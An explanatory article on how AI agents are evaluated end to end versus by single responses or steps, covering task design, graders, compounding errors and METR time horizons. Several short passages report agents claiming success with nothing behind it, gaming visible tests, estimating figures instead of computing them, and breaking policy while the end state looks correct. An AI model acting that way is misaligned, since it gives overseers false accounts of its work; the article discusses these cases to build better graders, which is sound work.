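# End-to-end evaluation of AI agents on messy real-world tasks, compared with scoring single responses

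## What is scored: a response, a step or a finished task

End-to-end evaluation tests AI agents, which are systems that answer questions and also carry out work with software tools. An evaluator gives the agent a whole task, lets it act until it stops, and then checks whether the task was completed. Response-level evaluation, an older method that is still common, scores a single answer to a single prompt. Step-level evaluation falls between the two and scores each of the agent's actions separately, usually against an action that a person has recorded as correct. The same system can do well under one method and badly under another, so a score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

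### The terms

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a database, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools and memory, passes back the result of each tool call and lets the model choose what to do next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post of January 2026, defines most of the field's working vocabulary. Anthropic concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. For testing purposes, the same model in a different scaffold is therefore a different agent.

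In an invented example, a company's air filter supplier emails it a crooked scan of invoice 3398, for 1,840 euros. The agent must read the scan and match it to a purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price. It must also notice that the supplier billed the same delivery three weeks earlier as invoice 3382, make the right entry in the ledger and write to the supplier. The right entry records the scan as a duplicate of invoice 3382 and adds no new debt, so the company still owes only 1,840 euros for the delivery.

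This assignment, with its fixed inputs and success criteria, is a task. One attempt at it is a run (Anthropic calls it a "trial"), and evaluators usually make several because a model's output varies. The transcript is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends, or the finished deliverable if the task was to produce one. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by telling the customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the invoice, the outcome is what the ledger and the outbox contain at the end of the run.

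Ground truth is the independent standard for a correct outcome. A grader is the program, model or person that compares the agent's outcome with that standard. Graders can also examine the transcript. The harness is the evaluation software that sets up the task, runs the agent and applies the grader. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so the two are easy to confuse.

The field has not yet settled on standard terms or practices. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked which terms the field should standardise. Six months later NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, excluded agent evaluations from its guide to good practice because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design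 and the closed environment the agent acts in.

### One invoice, three tests

A response-level test covers one part of the job and doesn't involve a ledger. The evaluator gives the model the scan and asks for the total, or describes the situation and asks for an email to the supplier. A program compares the model's total with 1,840. A person or a second model marks the email for courtesy and clarity.

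For a step-level test, somebody first does the job by hand and records each action. The recording might contain eight: open the email, open the attachment, search the purchase orders, open the right order, search the ledger for invoices against that order, open the earlier invoice, file the scan as its duplicate, and send the email. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of design for websites. At each step the agent receives the task, the current page and the actions so far, and must pick both the element to act on and the operation to perform. A step counts only if both are right. The previous actions always come from the recording, regardless of what the agent chose earlier, so every step starts from a correct position.

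In an end-to-end test, the evaluator gives the agent a working mailbox and ledger, then checks their contents after the agent has finished. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) scored simulated customer-service jobs this way in *τ-bench*. Their grader checks whether the final database is identical to the one correct result, and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1 and the score is their product, so a run that fails either check scores 0. For the invoice, the first check requires a single debt of 1,840 euros for the delivery, with the scan on file as a duplicate. The second requires an email that names both invoices and tells the supplier that the company will pay once. The completion rate is the share of tasks that pass every such check. It is also called the success rate or, as *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*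 (2025) notes, the task goal completion rate.

Suppose an agent makes only one mistake. It reads the total correctly and writes a courteous, well-organized email, so it passes both response-level tests. In the step-level test, it follows the recorded path as far as the earlier invoice, then assumes the new invoice number means a second delivery and records a new debt. The evaluator marks that action wrong and restores the recorded history, and the agent then sends the correct email. It gets seven of eight actions right, or 87.5%. In the end-to-end test, nobody corrects the mistake, so the ledger shows 3,680 euros owed for goods worth 1,840, and the email promises payment of both invoices.

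That run fails despite its seven correct actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses a scoring rule designed for such errors. An episode succeeds only if the agent has carried out every requested step exactly once and has done nothing that was blocked, cancelled or never requested. The paper's reason is that one repeated or omitted action fails the user, however well the other turns went.

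A second agent fails both response-level tests because it misreads the crooked total as 1,340 and writes curt, clumsy emails. When given the whole job, it ignores the purchase orders and searches the mailbox for older messages from the supplier. It finds the first invoice there as a clean file, with the same delivery number and a legible total of 1,840. It then looks up invoice 3382 in the ledger, where the entry already names the purchase order, files the scan as a duplicate and sends two clumsy sentences that contain everything the supplier needs. The run passes because the outcome is correct, although only the first two and last two of its eight actions match the recording.

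Deng and colleagues also report a whole-task figure, which counts a task as successful only if every step succeeds. This stricter rule does not fix the problem with step-level scoring. It correctly fails the first agent but also fails the second, which is a false fail: a good outcome graded as a failure. A false pass is the reverse. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can produce false fails, since a task may have several valid paths and their stored web pages cover only those reached in the recording. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the same objection to matching action sequences and checked the resulting state of the website instead. Recording more paths does not solve the problem, because *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) calls annotating every possible one "prohibitively expensive".

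### What each level needs and misses

| Level | What it needs | What it costs | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Prompts with known answers, or a judge for open-ended ones | Often one model call per item, plus grading | Misread figures, false statements, poor tone, unclear wording | Whether the agent would act correctly on its answer; any effect on the ledger |
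| Step | A recorded correct path, or a person's label on each action | Hand recording or labelling of every task, then a model call per step | The point where the agent chose a wrong tool, field or button | Valid routes that nobody recorded; the damage one error does to later steps |
| End-to-end | A working environment that the evaluator can reset, and a ground truth | Many model calls per run, several runs per task, and the building of the environment | Wrong, missing or doubled entries; claims of success with nothing behind them | Where the fault arose; broken rules that leave no mark on the final state |

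Scoring a finished task costs more than scoring a single response. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its test set of 1,091 tasks takes around 13,000 model calls, about twelve per task. Calls also get longer as the transcript grows, and some scaffolds make more calls than others. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports costs for agents on 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. One pairing of scaffold and model cost $73 for the set and another cost $1,686, or about 44 cents and $10 a question.

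Most criticism of end-to-end scoring concerns the last cell of the table. Yao and colleagues concede that a perfect score may be "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent can issue the right refund without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks company policy but leaves the database in the same state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this corrupt success and observes that the main agent benchmarks check the end state and seldom report how the agent reached it. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded each run using a trace of the agent's actions, the logs of the services it used and a snapshot of the environment afterwards. A plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that grading from all this evidence caught, and 13% of the robustness failures, such as not recovering from a tool error.

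Anthropic's engineers recommend grading what the agent produced over the path it took. They found that checking for specific tool calls in a set order made tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen. This advice is compatible with checking for steps that cause harm. A grader should check whether the agent paid an invoice without the required approval, because that harms the company even when the sum is right. It does not need to check whether the agent opened the mailbox before the purchase orders, since doing so harms nobody.

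Newer step-level work has moved in this direction, away from matching a fixed path. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), people labelled each agent action by whether it was effective, so an agent can still earn credit for a route that wasn't recorded beforehand. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) adds similar step-level scoring to OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks that had scored only the final state. A model judge reviews runs of up to hundreds of steps and decides which subgoal each step served and whether it made progress. Labelling takes human effort, and the judge needs to be checked against human labels, but neither method would penalise the second invoice agent merely for its detour.

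### What response-level scoring is still good for

Scoring single responses is cheap and fast. A team that has changed one line of its instructions to the model can run a thousand extraction prompts over lunch and score them by exact matching, without a judge. Open-ended answers no longer need a person to grade each one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's judgements of chat answers agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that such judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own output.

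Small tests also locate faults. If the invoice agent fails half its runs, the end-to-end score doesn't show whether it cannot read crooked scans or cannot recognise a duplicate. Testing it on two hundred crooked scans with known totals would show within minutes whether reading them is the problem. Checkpoints inside a longer run also help locate faults, as *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found with agents on computer-security tasks. On one task meant to test whether an agent could reuse something it had obtained earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reuse, but the checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed before it had anything to reuse.

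Some qualities exist only in the wording. The second agent's email passed because it contained the right facts, but a supplier who receives such emails every week may judge the company by how they are written. Scoring tone and clarity requires a rubric, a written list of requirements that a grader marks the text against. Anthropic's example of a support task scores both the outcome and the wording. It checks the state of the ticket and the refund, and uses a model with a rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

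### How agent benchmarks began

Language-model testing developed around questions and answers. A typical example is *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (MMLU, 2020), which uses multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from psychology to college mathematics. Chatbots then led evaluators to compare open-ended answers, and in May 2023 a multi-university group launched Chatbot Arena (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). A visitor there writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues turned such votes into a ranking of models. The method has since spread to larger pieces of work, such as the complete data-science reports that people vote between on *DSArena* (2026).

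Several agent benchmarks appeared in 2023, when the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) still described agent evaluation as being in its infancy. AgentBench combined eight environments, including a computer terminal, a database and a card game. It scored several by whole-task success but web browsing by the share of correct steps. WebArena supplied working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content manager. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, applied each model's proposed change to the code and ran the project's tests. The first models tested wrote the change in one go from files supplied to them, so they were graded on the change's effect even though they did little as agents. In contrast, the questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) require browsing, file reading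 and long chains of steps, but the grader checks only one short answer, comparing it almost letter for letter with the correct one. In 2024, τ-bench added a simulated customer, who reveals what they want only in conversation, and a policy document that the agent must obey.

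## Why good responses do not add up to finished tasks

An agent can fail a task at any step, so one that does well on each step separately may still finish few whole tasks. In the simplest model, a task has n steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is then p^n. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

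By the same formula, an agent must get about 99.5% of its steps right to finish nine in ten 20-step tasks. Small gains in accuracy near 100% therefore matter more than they appear to. An agent has even odds of finishing a task of about 14 steps if p is 0.95, 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 steps if p is 0.999. On a response-level test, a model that moved from 99% to 99.9% would seem to have had almost no room left to improve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) takes its title from this mismatch.

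### Errors that get repaired, and errors that spread

Agents notice some of their own mistakes. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of them, each step fails with probability (1-p)(1-r). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to about 82%. If the agent repairs only half its errors, that chance is about 60%. Repair therefore matters as much as accuracy. An agent that fixes four in five of its errors can complete a task about five times as long, with the same chance of success, as one that fixes none.

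A response-level test cannot measure r, because the model has no later step at which to notice its error. A step-level test that restores the correct history after every action cannot measure it either. Using a single value of r is a simplification, because some errors leave no visible trace and others cannot be undone. The invoice agent that recorded a second debt, for example, might have noticed the doubled total in the ledger and reversed the entry, but it could not have taken back its email to the supplier.

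The model also holds only if errors are independent, and they aren't. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 95%, but it finishes 56% of 20-step tasks, because its errors cluster in the tasks it finds hard. GPT-5's results show strong clustering in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that the AI evaluation nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

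Clustering makes p^n too pessimistic, but other simplifications make it too optimistic. An early mistake changes the inputs to every later step, so an agent that picks the wrong supplier record may carry out ten more steps correctly on the wrong account. An average over steps also gives every error the same weight, even though opening the wrong purchase order only adds one call for the invoice agent, while entering the debt twice fails the task.

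### What experiments show about longer tasks

The most direct way to test for compounding is to keep the work constant and vary only how much of it the model must do at once, or how many pieces it arrives in. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) varied the number of pieces, using 15 models and six kinds of text-generation task. Each model received a task either as one complete instruction or through a simulated conversation that began underspecified and supplied the details over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in conversation. The models' best-case ability fell somewhat, and their consistency from run to run fell much more. Laban and Hayashi concluded that models which take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover", which means a low r in the formula.

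Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do the work but misread what the user wants when the request arrives in fragments. A method they built on this idea recovered much of the lost performance across several models. If they are right, part of the drop comes from missing information and would not appear in a long task that the user fully specified at the start.

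*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates execution by giving the model both the plan and all the facts it needs. At each turn, the model only has to look up values in a list and add them to a running total. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single turn. Accuracy fell partly because models made more errors when the conversation already contained their earlier errors. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

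However, reasoning models can make more mistakes on the same steps when more steps follow. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds the next. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. In the first experiment, the model attempted 100 such pairs, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. In further experiments on fresh problems, the gaps were 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points, and 31.5 points with a different model at 48 and 96 steps.

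These results undermine the use of a fixed p. If the success rate on the short chains (87%) reflected a constant error rate for each problem, the model should have completed at least 76% of the 48-step chains. Zhao's figures imply that it completed no more than about 22%. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from the request for more answers. The errors were also concentrated in some steps. In one experiment, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued, while the rate on the first six steps did not differ. The chains are artificial, and both models are small and had no tools to check their arithmetic. Even so, an evaluator who measures step accuracy on short tasks and raises it to a higher power will probably overestimate how often the same model completes long ones.

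Agents working on websites face sources of error that are absent from chains of arithmetic. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Unlike its predecessor, Mind2Web, it makes the agent continue from wherever its own clicks have led. People judged the outcomes, and agents scored far lower than they had on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark of web tasks. Only OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. WebVoyager also grades whole tasks, so compounding alone cannot explain the drop, which also reflects harder tasks and stricter judging. Later in 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested newer models on the same 300 tasks, in 22 combinations of model and scaffold. The best, GPT-5 running in SeeAct, completed 42.3%.

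### METR's time horizon

Step counts are an awkward measure of task length outside controlled experiments, because one agent may need ten actions for a job and another forty. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task under roughly the same conditions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.

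One standard formula gives the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(-1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and less when the curve is shallower. METR would expect an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself usually works several times faster.

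METR's definition of a task excludes the compounding that comes from stringing independent problems together. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a manager could give them to a thousand people at once. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

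Horizons have grown so quickly that the tasks can no longer measure them well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and people had been timed on just five of those. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

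METR returned to the problem on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

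METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, well specified and mostly about software, and that a program can grade them. The people it times are new to the task, so a two-hour task takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need far less. Agents also did worse on the tasks that METR rated messier, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

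### The half-life reading and the objections to it

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same risk of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. This is p^n again, with n counting human minutes instead of steps. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task one half-life long, a 25% chance at two half-lives, and an 80% chance at about a third of a half-life.

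The model is appealing because a single measured number gives a horizon for any level of reliability. An agent with a 12-hour half-life should manage 80% success on tasks of just under four hours, but 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A business that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have to hand over work in very small pieces. These forecasts depend on the shape of the curve, though. If METR's logistic form holds instead and β is 0.8, the same agent reaches 80% at about two hours and 99% at just over two minutes.

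Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. As Zhao recounts, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when it declines. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

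Zhao argues that a falling failure rate across a set of tasks does not show that the rate falls within each task. If an agent loses half its remaining runs in each hour of human work on half of all tasks, and never fails on the other half, then 25% of all runs fail in the first hour, 17% of the survivors fail in the second and 10% in the third. The overall failure rate falls, although the rate on each task is constant, because runs on the hard tasks drop out of the pool. When Zhao simulated agents with constant failure rates on tasks of varying difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which a reader would have taken for a steep decline. A logistic horizon curve with β below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task.

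If an agent's six runs on a task nearly always agree, difficulty must vary a great deal between tasks, and this variation may explain the apparent decline. Zhao cites an anonymous 2026 analysis that corrected METR's data for this variation and found shapes above 1, meaning that failure became more likely as a task went on. But the correction assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, an assumption that failed in Zhao's arithmetic experiments. METR's data can't resolve this because each task appears at only one length. To resolve it, evaluators would have to record at fixed checkpoints whether runs are still on track, using tasks that share an opening.

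The time a task takes a human may also be a poor measure of how many chances an AI system has to fail at it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for these systems barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, success does not fall as human working time increases.

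The half-life is still useful as a rough warning that agents are highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than the headline horizon, but it is not safe to calculate with. In March, METR (2026) judged that better modelling might raise its 80% horizons by around 20%, and could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

### Where smaller tests do predict the result

Response-level scores can still help predict task completion. On a two-step job, 95% accuracy per step gives about 90% success. If two agents face the same steps and repair errors equally well, the one with higher step accuracy will finish more tasks, so a response-level test can rank them even when it cannot predict how many tasks either will finish. It can also predict the completion rate when nearly all failures come from one weakness, such as misreading crooked scans.

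The growth trend in time horizons seems to carry over better than the horizons themselves. METR found similar exponential growth when it extended its method to other fields, but the horizons differed widely between fields. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were far less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

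Forecasters sometimes go further and estimate a model's horizon from its general capability score, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Compounding explains only some of that gap, because the companies' research tasks are also messier than METR's.

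A general score can also miss differences between models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable, and neither model met the standard on any task.

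## Building a task with a known start and a checkable end

Hong graded Epoch's tasks by hand, which takes expert time on every run. A program can do the grading instead if the evaluator fixes how each task starts and what must be true when it ends. Most of the effort then goes into building the task, and the evaluator has to make several decisions before anyone writes the grader.

### From a body of work to a repeatable task

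A score applies only to the kind of work the tasks came from, so an evaluator begins by choosing that work. For the invoice agent, it might be handling every supplier invoice the company receives in a year. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed to cover a much wider range of professional work that people do on a computer. They took the 1,016 occupation entries in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs, used a model to screen out work that isn't digital, and grouped the rest into 51 fields. They added four fields for newer kinds of work that the official classification lacks.

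Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this way of choosing is a mistake. Because AI's impact is very uneven across the economy, they think a benchmark that tracks frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those models matter most. Their benchmark includes chip design and cybersecurity and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The better choice depends on how the score will be used. A labour ministry asking how much office work agents can do needs the broad population, while a bank deciding whether to pay for the most expensive model would learn more from the narrow one.

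The next step is to sample tasks. With a random sample, the score would estimate the completion rate across the whole population, but benchmark builders can rarely draw one. Sun and colleagues asked experts to upload past projects that had taken them days or weeks, so their sample depends on who volunteered and what they were free to share. The mix of difficulty also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold passed a larger share of the full task pool than of the public subset, because that subset contains the entire hardest tier.

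Anthropic suggests that a team just starting out use 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. These tasks are good for finding faults, but they would probably understate the completion rate, since every one began as a failure. A company whose agent is already in use can also sample tasks from live traffic. Anthropic also advises testing cases where a behaviour should not occur. The invoice set needs some genuine second deliveries at the same price, because without them an agent that filed every repeated amount as a duplicate would get full marks.

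Each run must then begin with the same files, database records, mailbox and date. The date is easy to forget, but if the ledger's clock keeps running, the supplier's earlier invoice is three weeks old in the first test and six months old when somebody repeats it, and the accounting period may have closed. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses replicas of 11 well-known websites, including Airbnb and Gmail, with fixed prices, availability, messages, dates and time zones. The evaluator can switch on slow responses or errors when a test calls for them. The replicas also log the agent in automatically and have no CAPTCHAs, which makes runs repeatable but removes obstacles that the agent would meet on the live sites.

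With the start fixed, the evaluator writes the request. Anthropic says the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, and two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an outcome. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, showed that an agent can fail through no fault of its own when a request for a script doesn't say where to save it but the tests check for the file in one particular place. The request can still leave out facts the agent can find. For example, "Process this invoice and reply to the supplier" is enough if the company's policy on duplicate invoices is among the files.

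The ground truth is either the correct final state of a set of records or an expert's finished deliverable. After the evaluator writes a grader around it, a person should do the task from the starting state and submit the result for grading. A passing result, which Anthropic calls a reference solution, proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct outcome. When a frontier model fails a task in all 100 runs, Anthropic's engineers first suspect a problem with the task.

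The grader also needs to be tested on wrong outcomes that it should reject, the first being the unchanged starting state. In the invoice task, the company owes 1,840 euros for the delivery before the agent does anything and should owe the same afterwards, so a grader that checked only the balance would pass an agent that never opened the email.

Finally, the harness has to discard each run's changes before the next run starts. If the first agent files the scan as a duplicate and the second starts with the same ledger, the second finds the job already done. Simultaneous runs need separate copies of the environment for the same reason.

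### What each kind of check misses

τ-bench compares the whole database with the expected one, so it catches an unintended change to any record. It misses a broken rule if the final records are still correct, and it fails runs that reach a good outcome the task's author did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the evaluation as written, although the customer got a better solution than the expected one.

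If every action always has the same effect, an evaluator grading the final state of a database can rebuild that state from the starting state and the list of actions. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates business environments for agents, does this. An evaluator who finds a mistake in a grader could then correct it and rescore old runs without paying to run the agent again.

**Running hidden tests.** In SWE-bench, a change to a program passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. METR (2025) notes that an agent is much less likely to game tests it cannot see. But tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a project's maintainers might still reject a change that passes them all. METR therefore compared test results with human judgement. For one randomly chosen run per task, people decided whether the project could merge the change without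 substantial extra work.

**Inspecting files and applications.** OSWorld's grading scripts examine files, application settings, database contents and parts of the interface. WebArena's scripts check the website's underlying state, for example whether an order exists rather than just whether a confirmation page appeared. These scripts miss anything they don't check, and they seldom show how the agent obtained a value. One task in *Agents' Last Exam* asks for the results of a simulation of plastic flowing into a mould, each within 1% of a hidden reference. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from a completed simulation, and scored 0.476 out of 1. Any estimate within 1% of the reference would have earned the same credit as a simulated result.

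**Checking that nothing else changed.** The harness saves a copy of the environment before and after the run, and the grader compares the two. Garg and colleagues apply this method to website data stored in the browser and require an exact match on each expected change. To catch damage too, a grader must fail any run that makes a change not on the list of expected changes. It will still miss changes that the agent reversed before stopping and anything outside the saved copy, such as a payment that has reached an outside bank. The list must also allow for harmless changes, such as an email being marked as read when the agent opens it or a record's timestamp updating when the agent saves it.

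Exact comparison is hardest to use when several end states are correct. Suppose the invoice agent records the scan as a new debt, notices the doubled total and reverses the entry. The ledger now has two more lines than if the agent had filed the scan as a duplicate, but the company owes 1,840 euros either way. A comparison of whole ledgers fails the repaired run, while a grader that adds up the open debt for the delivery passes both runs.

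To make such allowances, evaluators can state in the request which outcome they want, list every acceptable end state, set a tolerance for numbers, or ignore fields such as timestamps and automatically generated record numbers. They can also check only the properties that all correct outcomes share. Each allowance reduces false fails but can let an error pass unnoticed, so the evaluator should decide what is acceptable before seeing any runs. For the reversed entry, the evaluator should ask the company's accountants.

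### ThinkingBox and the quiet room

ThinkingBox is Microsoft's harness for testing agents on business tasks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes four connected pieces in every task: a known initial state with an expected outcome, a fixed set of tools that are the agent's only way to change records, a simulated user, and a clean environment for each run. Together they ensure that the final records result from one agent's work in one run.

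One travel task begins with a hotel booking that has no special requests and a support ticket that is still open. The customer first writes only that they have a booking coming up and would like a quiet room. A second model plays the customer. It has private instructions containing the booking reference and the preference for a room away from elevators and ice machines, but reveals these details only when asked. The agent has to obtain them, add the request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved with the right resolution code. It must also tell the customer that a quiet room is subject to availability.

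When the conversation ends, the harness collects the records and computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever any part of the data changes. The grader compares it with the hash of the expected database. Because an agent can word its reply in many valid ways, a judge model then answers a single yes-or-no question: does the reply say that the preference depends on availability? The run passes only if both checks pass. In Microsoft's example of a failure, an agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of requests is still empty. The transcript looks like a success, but the run fails because the hashes differ.

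Microsoft also shows a looser set of checks for the same task: the booking contains the request, the ticket is solved and the resolution code is correct. An agent that added the request and then cancelled another guest's booking would pass these checks but rightly fail the hash comparison. The hash comparison would also fail an agent that left a harmless extra note on the ticket, this time wrongly, while the looser checks would pass it. Both versions compare the request's exact wording, so an agent that wrote "away from lifts" could fail either of them unless the booking tool standardises the text.

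For each run, the harness starts fresh copies of the programs that hold the records and provide the tools, so many runs can go on at once without touching one another's records. It loads the initial data into these copies and shuts them down afterwards, even if the run crashed. The agent never sees the commands for loading data, reading it out and shutting down the programs, which are separate from its tools.

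Microsoft worked with the data company Toloka to write 507 tasks for five fictional organisations, in retail, car insurance, travel, online banking and consulting. It ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task, for a total of about 122,000 runs. All 12 models are older than the GPT-6 generation, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing them with one another. GPT-5.4 had the highest average completion rate at 65.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 58.5%, and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest at 4.7%. Only the top two exceeded 50% in all five domains. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.9% in retail, nearly matching GPT-5.4, but only 14.7% in car insurance.

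The averages also don't show how often a model could repeat a success. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 runs on 128 of the 507 tasks, failed all 20 on 45, and had mixed results on the other 334.

Microsoft sorted the failed runs by their main cause. On average across the models, the agent failed to recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup in 77.5% of them. In another 12.1% it made a wrong change, and in 2.5% it never attempted the required change. Only 7.9% failed because of the final response. Most failures thus began with a problem reported in the result of the agent's own tool call.

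### Agents' Last Exam

In ThinkingBox, the outcome is mostly a few changed records. *Agents' Last Exam*, led by the University of California, Berkeley, uses programs to grade professional deliverables such as financial workbooks, 3D models and instructions for milling machines. One workflow can supply several tasks, so Sun and colleagues count 1,490 tasks across 960 workflows. The milling workflow, for instance, has 18 workpieces that share a grader. About 150 of the tasks are public.

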